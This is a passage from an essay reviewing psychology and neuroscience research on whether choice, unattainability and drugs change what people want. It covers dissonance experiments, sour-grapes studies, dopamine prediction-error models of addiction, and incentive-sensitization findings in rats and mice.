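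Researchers usually measure such effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two averages by the typical variation between people. An older review estimated the free-choice effect at 0.61. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the problem properly and got 0.26. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 such studies, covering 2,191 people. They found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that it resulted from journals publishing only successful studies.

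Choosing probably changes how people rate and rank things, by about two-thirds as much as the older review suggested. This is the nearest any of these experiments comes to a changed ranking, but the items started out close together, so a small change was enough to reorder them. It is also unclear how long the change lasts. One team asked people to rate the items again three years later, but did not report a significant difference then between items chosen at the start and items chosen only at the end.

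### Children, monkeys and people with amnesia

If monkeys or small children showed the same effect, it could hardly depend on elaborate self-justification. In 2007 Louisa Egan and colleagues tested four-year-olds with stickers and capuchin monkeys with sweets. They looked for three stickers that a child liked equally, say red, blue and green, and offered a choice of red or blue. If the child took red, they then offered blue or green. Children chose the sticker they had just rejected only 37% of the time. When the experimenter had chosen the first sticker for them, they went on to choose the sticker the experimenter had held back 53% of the time.

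This result doesn't require a changed ranking, even though the study measured choices, which look like better evidence of one than ratings do. Chen and Risen point out that the children's first choice already gave information about their tastes. A child who prefers red to blue must have one of three orders: red-blue-green, red-green-blue or green-red-blue. Green ranks above blue in two of them. Children whose tastes never changed would therefore pick blue only about a third of the time, so 37% is roughly what we should expect.

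Egan and colleagues tried again in 2010. They had the children choose without seeing the items, and they gave the monkeys only the illusion of a choice. Izuma and Murayama think this solved the original problem but introduced others. The children's final choice was also blind, so it couldn't measure what they liked. The monkeys made ten further choices, which could also have changed their preferences if choosing has that effect. More recently, *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reported the effect in babies too young to talk, based on seven experiments with 189 babies.

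A study of people with amnesia bears more directly on Elster's account, in which people's wants adapt without their noticing. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001), Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues gave the free-choice task to patients with amnesia and found that their evaluations changed as much as those of other people. The researchers concluded that people can bring their attitudes into line with their behaviour fairly automatically, without remembering what they did.

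But their design was open to the same objection. Izuma and Murayama note that people who choose only after the second rating also have no memory of the choice when they rate the items, yet their ratings still spread. A later study, *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, found the reverse of the 2001 result. Preferences changed only for items that participants correctly remembered having chosen or rejected. People may also remember a choice better when they had a clear favourite, so this result doesn't prove that memory causes the change. For now, the patients' results show that their ratings changed but provide little evidence of why.

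### Arguing for higher fees

Psychologists have also studied dissonance by getting people to act against their opinions, a method they call induced compliance. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees might be asked to write an essay in favour of them. Being ordered to write it would give her an excuse. But if she agreed freely, then according to the theory she should reduce the conflict by coming to view higher fees more favourably.

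Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their test on a 1983 experiment that had only ten students in each condition and found an implausibly large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. One group was reminded that they could refuse, then wrote an essay in favour of an unpopular policy, usually a rise in fees. A second group was told to write the same essay. A third group was free to refuse but wrote about other policies the university might look into.

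Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant strong support, the volunteers averaged 2.60 and the instructed students 2.66. Those who had written about other policies averaged 2.14. Writing the essay therefore shifted opinion slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not people felt they had a choice.

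Critics replied that the instructed students may have felt dissonance too, because they did not feel very constrained and rated their freedom to refuse around the middle of the scale. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that the instructed group felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers still counted as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication can't refute the theory, but most of the earlier induced-compliance experiments they list had fewer than 25 people per condition.

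The small shift looks more like a changed belief than a changed want. Students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues consider this possibility, but note that it doesn't explain why students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than those who wrote about something else. However, among the volunteers, those who felt most conflicted ended up the least favourable to the policy. If discomfort drove the change, one would expect the opposite. This correlation doesn't support the idea that discomfort weakens a desire, but it isn't decisive, because the students who most hated the idea of higher fees may simply have felt worst about defending them.

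### When success looks unlikely

Sour grapes concern things that people can't get, whatever they choose. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied such outcomes in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave a short survey to 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university. It opened with one of five versions of a supposed expert forecast, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's victory would be for them, from 1 to 9.

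Republicans found a Bush presidency less desirable when he was forecast to lose, and Democrats did the same with Gore. Republicans also found a Gore presidency more desirable as his chances improved. Democrats shifted somewhat toward Bush in the same way, but that trend was only marginally significant. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

An election forecast also reveals what other voters think, which might itself have swayed people. In a second study, Kay and colleagues therefore told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Students rated a large cut less desirable when it was less likely, and a large rise less undesirable when it was more likely. The odds made no difference to their ratings of small changes.

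In both studies, people differed in how desirable they said the outcomes were, but their rankings appear to have stayed largely the same. Students rated cuts above rises whatever the odds, and party loyalty affected ratings of the candidates far more than the forecast did. Each person also saw only one version, so the researchers did not observe anyone's opinion changing. The stated odds can also give people information. A student who reads that the trustees will almost certainly raise fees may infer that the university badly needs the money, and so think better of the rise without wanting anything different.

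Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, came closest to giving people what had seemed out of reach. Across six experiments, 1,304 people in Norway and the United States received good or poor feedback at random, in most of the experiments on a practice round of a cognitive test. The researchers told half of the participants that they had scored in the top 20% and the other half that they were in the bottom 20%, regardless of how they had done (described in their Scientific American article, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*). Participants then predicted, on scales from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they came in the top 10% on the real test.

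Those who thought they had done badly predicted less happiness from a top score and, in the last experiment, less pride and gratitude. Then everyone received a top score. The people with poor feedback were as happy as the rest, and much happier than they had predicted. Before the top score, they had said that their performance on such tests had little to do with who they were or how well they would do in life, but afterward they stopped saying so. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

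This looks like a mistaken forecast. If failure had made people care less about doing well, success should have pleased them less when it came. Failure instead changed what they believed about their future feelings and what they said about the test. The mistake is unusual, because people more often overestimate how strongly future events will affect them.

A real change in taste could still have gone unnoticed, though. Elster thinks adapted wants can return as soon as the option is available again. A participant who lost interest in the test after the practice round and regained it with the top score would have given the same answers as one who never lost interest.

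Surprise could also have hidden a difference. People who expected to fail had more reason to be surprised by a top score. Suppose that, for people with good feedback, the score itself added 7 points of happiness and surprise added 1, while for people with poor feedback, the score added 5 and surprise added 3. Both groups would report a happiness of 8, even though the group with poor feedback had come to value the score less. A better experiment would be to ask people, before the real test, what they would give up for a guaranteed top score. That would measure how much they wanted it without relying on how they expected to feel.

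### Living with a colostomy

In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. The change can be permanent or reversible. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues compared patients who could have their colostomy or ileostomy, a similar operation, reversed with patients who could not. They expected the patients with no hope of reversal to adapt better.

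The researchers approached 107 patients at a Michigan hospital, of whom 96 were eligible and 74 returned the first survey, a week after going home. Three didn't know whether their operation was reversible, which left 41 patients with a reversible colostomy and 30 with a permanent one. The researchers surveyed them again after one month and six months, using a life satisfaction scale from 1 to 7 and a ladder from 0 (the worst life they could have) to 10 (the best).

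| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The permanent group improved on both measures. The reversible group's scores fell slightly on both, but the decline was not statistically significant. The two groups reported similar trouble with leaks and other symptoms, so an easier physical recovery doesn't seem to explain the difference.

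Familiarity doesn't explain the difference either. Both groups had lived with the same condition for the same length of time, so if people simply get used to things, as in von Weizsäcker's model, both should have improved. The difference seems to have depended on whether people believed that their old life was out of reach, as Elster's account would predict. Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons. Accepting a loss hurts, so people may put it off while they have an alternative. They may not want to make the effort to adapt if they might not need to. And the prospect of a better life may keep them aware of what is wrong with the present one.

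The sample was small, however, and it shrank during the study. Only 45 patients returned the six-month survey. Some patients in the reversible group had already had their reversal, and the researchers left out their later scores. In the end, 19 patients in the permanent group and 14 in the reversible group had usable scores from both the beginning and the end of the study. An analysis of these 33 alone gave much the same result. But the 14 were all still waiting for their reversal, and some may have been unhappy about the delay or its cause.

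Nobody could ethically assign such operations at random. Smith and colleagues argue that whether a colostomy is reversible depends mostly on anatomy, so the groups should not have differed much in personality. But cancer was a reason for surgery for 18 of the 30 patients with permanent colostomies and only 7 of the 41 with reversible ones, and someone who has just had a tumour removed may well become happier over the next six months. The researchers adjusted for sex, symptoms and the reason for the operation, but such an adjustment is of limited use with so few patients.

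Even if the result is right, it shows a change in how people felt about their lives, not in how they ranked living with a colostomy against living without one. Patients can be content with a colostomy and still be eager to have it reversed, and the surveys had no question about whether they would accept a reversal if offered one.

### How much of the sour-grapes story survives

People do devalue what they think they can't have. Kay and colleagues found this with candidates and fees, and Sjåstad and colleagues found it with test scores. In Kay's studies, people did this only when the outcome mattered to them, which fits Elster's idea that adaptation relieves frustration, since few people are frustrated at missing something they never cared about. The colostomy study adds some evidence that losing hope can make people feel better. But Elster's mechanism also requires tension to weaken the desire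 itself, and the best evidence on tension, from the 39 laboratories, is discouraging.

The evidence for a changed ranking comes mainly from free-choice experiments, in which people gave up one option by choosing another. The effect is real but small, and it may depend on how researchers measure it. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) describes a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, with incentives, that found no sign that merely choosing something made people prefer it.

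None of these studies followed anyone for more than six months after they lost something important. The would-be pilot had about ten years, and a desire might fade over that time in ways no experiment has captured. But her life could have turned out the same way even if her desire hadn't faded. The participants who expected little joy from a top score learned they were wrong because the researchers gave them one. Nobody will let her try the job first. If she wrongly believes that it would bore her, she may never apply, even after the airline relaxes its rule, and so never discover the mistake.

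## How drugs distort the signal from which values are learned

If Breakey is right about the would-be pilot, losing an option changed how she talked about flying but not how much she wanted it. Drugs could change a person's goals more deeply. They raise dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal one another. Dopamine seems to carry the prediction error from which the brain learns what things are worth.

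In the café example, the error moved from the coffee to the door as the newcomer learnt that the door led to coffee. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found something similar in monkeys. As Clark (2014) recounts in *Disordered gambling*, dopamine cells in the midbrain at first fired in a short burst when a monkey received fruit juice. Once the monkey had learnt that a visual signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead of the juice, which was no longer a surprise.

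The cells also respond when an expected reward doesn't arrive. In *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states*, Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2018) recorded them in rats that chose between two options, only one of which gave sugar. After five correct choices in a row, the sugar switched to the other option. Dopamine activity stayed high for longer after a win and fell rapidly after a loss. The match with δ isn't perfect, because the fall after a missing reward is much smaller than the burst after an unexpected one.

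### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Coffee stops producing a prediction error once the newcomer expects it. Cocaine may keep producing one, because it stops nerve cells from taking dopamine back up and so raises dopamine whether or not the user expected it. Nicotine and heroin raise dopamine less directly. In the animal studies that Clark reviews, intravenous stimulants increased dopamine in one reward area of the brain at least fivefold, while food increased it by 37%.

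Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned this idea into a model by adding a surge, D, to the usual prediction error:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D).

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary error plus the surge. The second keeps δ from falling below D, however high the learner's expectations, so the drug always seems better than expected.

Suppose coffee and a drug each have a reward of 10, nothing follows either, and the learning rate is 0.5. The drug also produces a surge of 2. The table shows the value of the situation that leads to each.

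| Trial | Coffee: δ | Coffee: value afterwards | Drug: δ | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 9.84 | 2 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 9.92 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 9.96 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 9.98 | 2 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 2 | 17.5 |

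For the first three trials, the learner values the drug as it would a slightly better coffee. On the fourth, the ordinary error plus the surge would be 10 − 10.5 + 2 = 1.5, but the floor raises it to 2. From then on, the value rises by 1 on every trial and never levels off. Without the floor, it would settle at 12, where the ordinary error of −2 cancels the surge. The floor therefore causes the endless growth, since the surge alone would only make the learner overvalue the drug by a fixed amount.

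The learner can still choose a large enough alternative over the drug, but the alternative has to get larger as the learner gains experience. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced drug choices only about half as steeply as it reduced choices of natural rewards. Redish suggests that this may be why paying people to stay off cocaine works, but only partly, and predicts that it should work best early on.

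Redish thinks it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, since the brain adapts to drugs. One version of the model therefore weakens the effect of all rewards and surges by 1% with each dose. In the example, the drug's value would level off at a little over 100. But after 100 doses, a coffee worth 10 would register as only about 3.7. Some human evidence is consistent with this. *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals, mainly because their brains responded less to the rewards they received. But people whose brains already responded weakly to rewards may also be more likely to become addicted.

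### What rats learn about a second cue

Redish's model makes an unusual prediction about blocking, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in the 1960s. The textbook chapter *Cue Competition & Extinction Effects* describes how Kamin taught animals that a tone came before a shock, then presented the tone together with a light, again followed by a shock. Animals that hadn't heard the tone before learnt to fear the light, but those that already feared the tone learnt little about the light. They expected the shock as soon as they heard the tone, so there was no error left to learn from.

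If cocaine always produces an error of at least D, it should prevent blocking. A rat that already expects cocaine when it hears a tone should still get a positive error when the drug arrives, so it should learn to value a light that comes on with the tone. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur, with a cue that already predicted cocaine interfering with learning about a new one, much as it would have with food.

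This is strong evidence against the floor but not against the surge. In the example, a learner with a surge and no floor would stop at 12, where its error would be zero, so a second cue would gain nothing. Other findings fit the model better. In trained rats, both the cue and the cocaine itself release dopamine, as Redish would expect, though Clark describes the tests in humans as more equivocal.

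The floor also gives the wrong result for punishment. Suppose a shock worth −16 follows the very first dose. The total reward is 10 − 16 = −6, and adding the surge gives −4, but the floor raises this to +2. The value of the drug rises even though the shock outweighed its reward. Among real animals, by contrast, it usually takes prolonged drug use before any ignore punishment.

Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, proposed an early fix in which long exposure to the drug raises the learner's standard for what counts as a good reward. Their model allows blocking to occur with cocaine. However, Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, argue that earlier models still make wrong predictions about the first punished doses.

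### Different values at different levels

People with long-standing addictions often say they want to quit, and in experiments some work hard for a drug they rate as worth little. A model with a single value for the drug can't easily represent this conflict, so Keramati and Gutkin use several values.

In their model, an action such as making tea has an abstract plan at the top, smaller steps such as boiling water below it, and particular movements at the bottom. Each level has its own estimate of what the action is worth, and each learns partly from the one above. They base this on the anatomy of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where dopamine connections spiral from regions that deal with abstract plans towards regions that deal with movements.

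When the only reward comes at the end of the action, the error at a given level is roughly

δ = (value at the level above) − (value at this level) + D.

The prediction error δ has no floor, so it can fall to zero, at which point learning stops. This happens when the value each level assigns to the drug exceeds that of the level above by D. The bias is small between any two adjacent levels but accumulates down the hierarchy.

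Keramati and Gutkin (2012) used a reward of 10, a surge of 2 and a punishment of 16 in a simulation that they also describe in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*. With five levels and the surge acting on each, those numbers give the following results.

| Level | Food | Food, then punishment | Drug | Drug, then punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
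| Abstract plan | 10 | −6 | 12 | −4 |
| Second | 10 | −6 | 14 | −2 |
| Third | 10 | −6 | 16 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | −6 | 18 | 2 |
| Movements | 10 | −6 | 20 | 4 |

When a drug is paired with punishment, the plan to take it has a negative value but the movements involved in taking it have a positive one, whereas food paired with punishment has a negative value at every level, from the plan to the movements.

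The level with the most certain estimate controls what the person does. Abstract plans are simple and quick to learn, so the upper levels have control at first, and an early punishment can put someone off the drug before the lower levels have learnt much. With long practice, the lower levels' estimates become more precise and control shifts to them. On this account, relapse happens when stress or a fresh dose weakens the upper levels' control, because the lower levels still retain the old values.

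The repaired model also allows blocking, but blocking is complete only after long training. After moderate training, the upper levels should have finished learning about the drug while the lower levels are still learning, so a second cue should still gain some value at the lower levels. This prediction would be worth testing. So far, support for the model is mostly indirect. In rats that took cocaine for three weeks, a drug cue released dopamine early in the part of the striatum that the model links to plans, but only later in the part it links to movements. Damage to the first part prevented the later change in the second. The model reproduces these results, but Keramati and Gutkin already knew of them.

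Drugs may also distort the signal more simply, by reducing the effect of losses. When Verharen and colleagues injected 25 rats with cocaine or amphetamine, the rats found the sugar as quickly as usual but completed fewer swaps. The researchers fitted a model with separate learning rates for wins and losses, and only the rate for losses fell. If an option worth 10 stops giving rewards, a learner with a loss rate of 0.5 will value it at 1.25 after three failures, while one with a rate of 0.1 will still value it at about 7.3. However, after the first swap, the injected rats tended to return to the wrong option even when they had just won at the right one.

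Gambling is a problem for any account of addiction that requires a chemical surge, because a slot machine delivers no drug. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *A unified framework for addiction*, proposed a broader theory in which addiction can arise from several weak points in how people make decisions. Clark explains that for gambling they stress big early wins, which produce large positive errors, and the way people interpret losses. A gambler may dismiss a loss as a special case (the wrong machine, say, or the wrong day) instead of lowering the value he places on the game. In one group with gambling disorder, 26% recalled a big win the first time they played, averaging $620, though such memories are not very reliable. A gambler who explains away losses has a false belief about the odds, which makes him more like Tom with his closed bridge than like Ruth.

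### Switching on the dopamine cells directly

Drugs do many things besides raising dopamine. To isolate dopamine's effect, researchers can make dopamine cells sensitive to light and let an animal switch them on with a laser.

Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let eight mice activate their own dopamine neurons with a laser. Pressing one of two levers turned the laser on for five seconds. The mice soon learnt to press that lever, although they weren't hungry and got nothing else for it. Four control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not. The mice that learnt pressed as much in a second hour as in the first, whereas an animal pressing for food slows down as it fills up.

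The mice's pressing was surprisingly flexible for what sounds like a routine running out of control. When the researchers swapped the levers, the mice switched levers too. When each stimulation required three or five presses instead of one, they pressed more and got about as many stimulations as before. They soon slowed down if the number of presses required kept rising after every stimulation. When the laser stopped working, they cut back at once, faster than animals usually do when food stops coming. They also learnt to press less when the laser came on only if they left the lever alone.

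Redish's model does not easily explain the rapid stop. A situation that the learner values at 17.5 should take longer to lose its appeal than one it values at 10, and the gap should be much wider after hundreds of presses. Redish acknowledges that models of this type poorly describe what happens when rewards, even natural ones, disappear.

Rossi and colleagues also let four mice keep the laser on by holding the lever down. If the stimulation had felt good from moment to moment, the mice should have learnt to hold the lever longer, but their presses got shorter. This suggests that a burst of dopamine can make an animal work for something without giving it immediate pleasure, although pleasure might come later, or even from the stimulation ending.

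### Mice that carry on despite a shock

About one in five cocaine users eventually becomes addicted, and in mice, too, only some keep taking the drug when they are punished for it. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, let 35 mice give themselves cocaine through a tube into a vein, in twelve daily sessions of five hours. Later, every third dose came with an electric shock, which a light signaled in advance. Twenty-seven mice cut back sharply and eight carried on much as before.

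Nothing in the mice's earlier behaviour predicted which of them would persist. The eight that did had not taken more cocaine than the others or worked harder for it in a test where each dose took more effort than the last. With so few persisters, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result doesn't suggest that they were simply the mice that wanted cocaine most.

The difference seems to have developed during the punishment. Pascoli and colleagues measured the connections to the striatum from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps compare the value of options. After the mice had learnt to take cocaine, but before any shocks, connections onto one type of cell had strengthened in all of them. After the shocks, the mice that persisted also had stronger connections onto a second type of cell, while the mice that gave up had lost the earlier strengthening.

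Even without cocaine, some mice will endure punishment to stimulate their own dopamine cells, as Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) found in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*. Pascoli and colleagues' cocaine paper summarises a later self-stimulation experiment in which the group changed the connections directly. Strengthening them made mice that had given up press compulsively, and weakening them in mice that had persisted had the opposite effect, so the connections help cause the persistence. Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020) report in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* that about half of animals persist when they stimulate dopamine cells directly, compared with about 20% when they take cocaine.

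How long an animal persists despite shocks may depend as much on how bad the shock is for it as on how much it values the reward. Suppose two mice both value three stimulations at 10, but the shock that comes with the third has a value of -12 for one mouse and -8 for the other. The first mouse stops and the second continues. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*. They sorted mice by how far they persisted in stimulating their dopamine cells when every third stimulation came with a shock. Persisters and quitters had worked equally hard for the stimulation when the effort it required kept rising. But in the persisters, cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in defensive reactions such as freezing and fleeing, responded much less to the shock.

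When Yang and colleagues suppressed this area in mice that had given up, the mice became more willing to put up with shocks. When the researchers activated it in persisters, the mice stimulated themselves less. The second result is harder to interpret, because activating an area that triggers freezing and fleeing might interrupt almost anything a mouse is doing.

### Does the user still want the drug?

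An animal could also keep pressing a lever out of habit, with no interest in what the lever delivers. Psychologists test for this by devaluing the outcome. Suppose a rat has learnt to press a lever for sugar. The experimenter makes the sugar unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats some, and then returns the rat to the lever. If the rat was pressing to get sugar, it should now press less. If the sight of the lever triggers the pressing, the rat should keep pressing as before. The lever delivers no sugar during the test, so the rat can't learn by pressing that it no longer likes sugar.

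Cocaine is harder to devalue than sugar because a rat eats sugar after pressing a lever for it, whereas a drug that enters the blood directly has no separate step like eating. Root et al. (2009) devalued cocaine anyway, and reported both habitual and goal-directed behaviour in *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine*.

The main human evidence for habit comes from *Carrots and sticks fail to change behavior in cocaine addiction*, a 2016 paper which Science in the Classroom annotates in *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*. Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) describe the task and reanalyse the data in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*. Seventy people with cocaine addiction and 55 others saw pictures of animals and learnt over 96 trials whether to press a left or right button for each to win points.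 The experimenters then said some pictures no longer earned points and told everyone not to respond to them. The cocaine users were more likely to keep pressing for those pictures.

One explanation is that the patients had never properly learnt which response earned what. They were slower to learn from feedback, but Lim and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to account for the difference. But the task involved points, not cocaine, and someone who presses a button too quickly may have trouble stopping themselves without acting mostly out of habit in the rest of their life. The patients had used cocaine for 16 years on average, and most were also dependent on opiates, so it is hard to say what caused the problem. Studies using the same task have found a similar tendency in heavy drinkers but not in long-term smokers, who have presumably also repeated their habit many times.

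The psychologist Lee Hogarth argues that drug seeking in people mostly stays goal-directed. In his view, people with addictions choose drugs because they value them highly, especially when they feel bad, and the evidence that habit has taken over is weak. Rossi's mice stopped pressing when the laser stopped, which fits this view better than the habit account. So does Redish's passing remark that people with addictions have very flexible methods of finding drugs. They borrow money, invent excuses and find a new dealer when the police arrest the old one. It's hard to see how a fixed response to a familiar situation could produce such varied behavior.

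Lüscher and colleagues set out both views and suggest that they may apply to different behaviour. Taking a drug that is already to hand may depend on the circuits that weigh reward against harm, as in the mice that endured shocks, while seeking a drug over a longer period may depend more on habit. The distinction is useful, but in people one might expect almost the reverse, since it is much easier to swallow a pill from the bedside table without thinking than to raise the money to buy drugs.

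### New goals and stronger routines

In Redish's model, the drug inflates the value of the situations and actions that lead to it. If those are particular movements in particular places, the drug has only strengthened a routine, and the user will keep going back to the same street corner after the dealer has moved. But Redish allows an action to be as general as obtaining the drug by any means. An inflated value for such a general action works like a goal, because the user will prefer the drug to more and more alternatives and find new ways to get it.

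In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the drug mostly inflates the value of movements. The user overvalues the drug slightly when he plans, but severe enough consequences still outweigh it, so he can sincerely want to quit and fail. The drug changes his routine more than his goals. A weakened response to losses need not change a goal either. Verharen's rats still wanted sugar but were slow to learn where it was.

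Rossi's mice are the clearest example of acquiring a new goal. They worked for laser stimulation, which they had never had before, and changed what they did when the way to get it changed. But the experiment did not make them choose between the laser and food or company, so it can't show that the new goal displaced an old one.

The mice that endured shocks are harder to classify. A mouse that will accept a shock to get cocaine has different preferences from one that won't, and in Pascoli's experiment this difference seems to have developed partly during the punishment. Yet the mice that persisted apparently didn't want the drug or the laser more than the others did. If the shocks are at all like losing a job or a marriage, some people may become addicted because such losses come to matter less to them, even though the drug appeals to them no more than to a casual user.

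The man on opioids sold his tools and arranged to meet a dealer on his daughter's birthday. Both took planning, so at least on those days he was pursuing the drug as a goal. Habit better explains what he does once he has the pills.

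## How wanting can grow without liking

The man on opioids may spend a whole day getting a drug he no longer enjoys much. Redish's model can't easily describe this, because it uses one value for both how good the drug is and how hard he will work to get it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separate these into liking and wanting. Wanting, which they also call incentive salience, is the pull that a thing or its cues have on someone's attention and actions. Liking is the pleasure of consuming it.

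Robinson and Berridge published their theory of addiction, called incentive sensitization, in 1993. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) sets it out in three steps. First, repeated drug use, especially in bouts with gaps between them, makes the dopamine systems of some people react more and more strongly to the drug and its cues. This is sensitization, the opposite of tolerance. Second, the change lasts for months or years after the person stops using the drug. Third, because these dopamine systems produce wanting and not pleasure, the person comes to want the drug more without liking it more.

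The last step was the controversial one. In the 1980s most researchers, including Robinson and Berridge, thought dopamine produced pleasure. If so, sensitized users should enjoy their drug more and need less of it, which doesn't fit addiction.

The theory applies to only some drug users. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and Robinson and Berridge think many of the others never become sensitized. Genes, sex, hormones and past stress affect who becomes sensitized.

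### Sweet tastes without dopamine

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and his colleagues used these expressions to measure liking, and expected that rats without dopamine would stop enjoying sugar. They destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the rats' striatum. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They also learned to dislike a sweet taste after the researchers paired it with illness.

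Losing dopamine also makes it hard to move, so the rats' failure to seek food could partly be a movement problem. But stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more signs of liking it. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost most of their dopamine cells, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do.

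Wanting can also occur without the person noticing. In an experiment by Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for an injection of salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too low to produce any pleasure or measurable change in the heart. The users said both buttons gave placebo and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users did the same for a tiny dose of morphine, although they wouldn't work for a real placebo.

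Some people pressed a button that delivered cocaine even though they believed that neither of the two buttons did. Robinson and Berridge see this as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. It doesn't fit the standard description of choice, but the drug might simply have strengthened the act of pressing that button without becoming a goal, as Turner argues can happen with reward.

### Bursts of wanting

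A sensitized dopamine system overreacts when the person meets a cue for the drug or vividly imagines taking it, rather than being overactive all the time. Stress or excitement can make the reaction stronger.

A simple calculation shows how this differs from a case in which the drug's learnt value keeps rising. Suppose the pull of an activity is its learnt value multiplied by how sensitive the dopamine system is to its cues. The man's learnt values are 8 for an evening with his children and 6 for opioids, and both sensitivities start at 1, so he goes home. Later, his sensitivity to drug cues rises to 2. When he passes the dealer's street, the drug's pull is 12, more than the 8 for an evening with his children, and he turns off towards the dealer. If he takes another route and meets no drug cues, he goes home as before. The drug's learnt value is still 6, and he may enjoy it as much as he used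 to.

Whether a cue triggers a craving also depends on the situation. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to smoke. As with sour grapes, the want is weaker while its object is out of reach, but nothing suggests that their opinion of smoking drops during the flight.

### The shock rod

Most people with addictions still like their drug to some extent. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) tested whether an animal could want something that gave it no pleasure at all. They put rats in a box with a metal rod, wrapped in electrified wire, sticking out from the wall. The rats could easily avoid the rod, but they got a mild shock if they touched it.

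Whenever a rat came within 2 cm of the shock rod, a laser switched on cells in its central amygdala, a region that helps mark things as important. Rossi and colleagues had used the same method on dopamine cells in mice. Control rats, whose cells didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, often after kicking bedding at it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time but soon came back to sniff the rod, and many chewed it.

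Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found a stronger effect. They stimulated central amygdala cells in general in one group of rats and only cells with the D1 dopamine receptor in another. Over three daily sessions of up to 20 minutes, both groups took an average of about 14 shocks per session, compared with 1.75 for the controls. The researchers removed any rat that reached 20 shocks, so the averages may understate how strongly the rats were drawn to the shock rod. When the researchers stimulated two other types of cell, the rats avoided the rod.

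Enjoyment of the laser does not seem to explain why the rats put up with the shocks. Only 7 of the 29 rats that Warlow and colleagues tested would work much for the laser alone. More of Nguyen and Berridge's rats did so, and those rats took slightly more shocks than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rats could also have had the laser without any shocks by staying close to the rod without touching it, but none of them took advantage of this.

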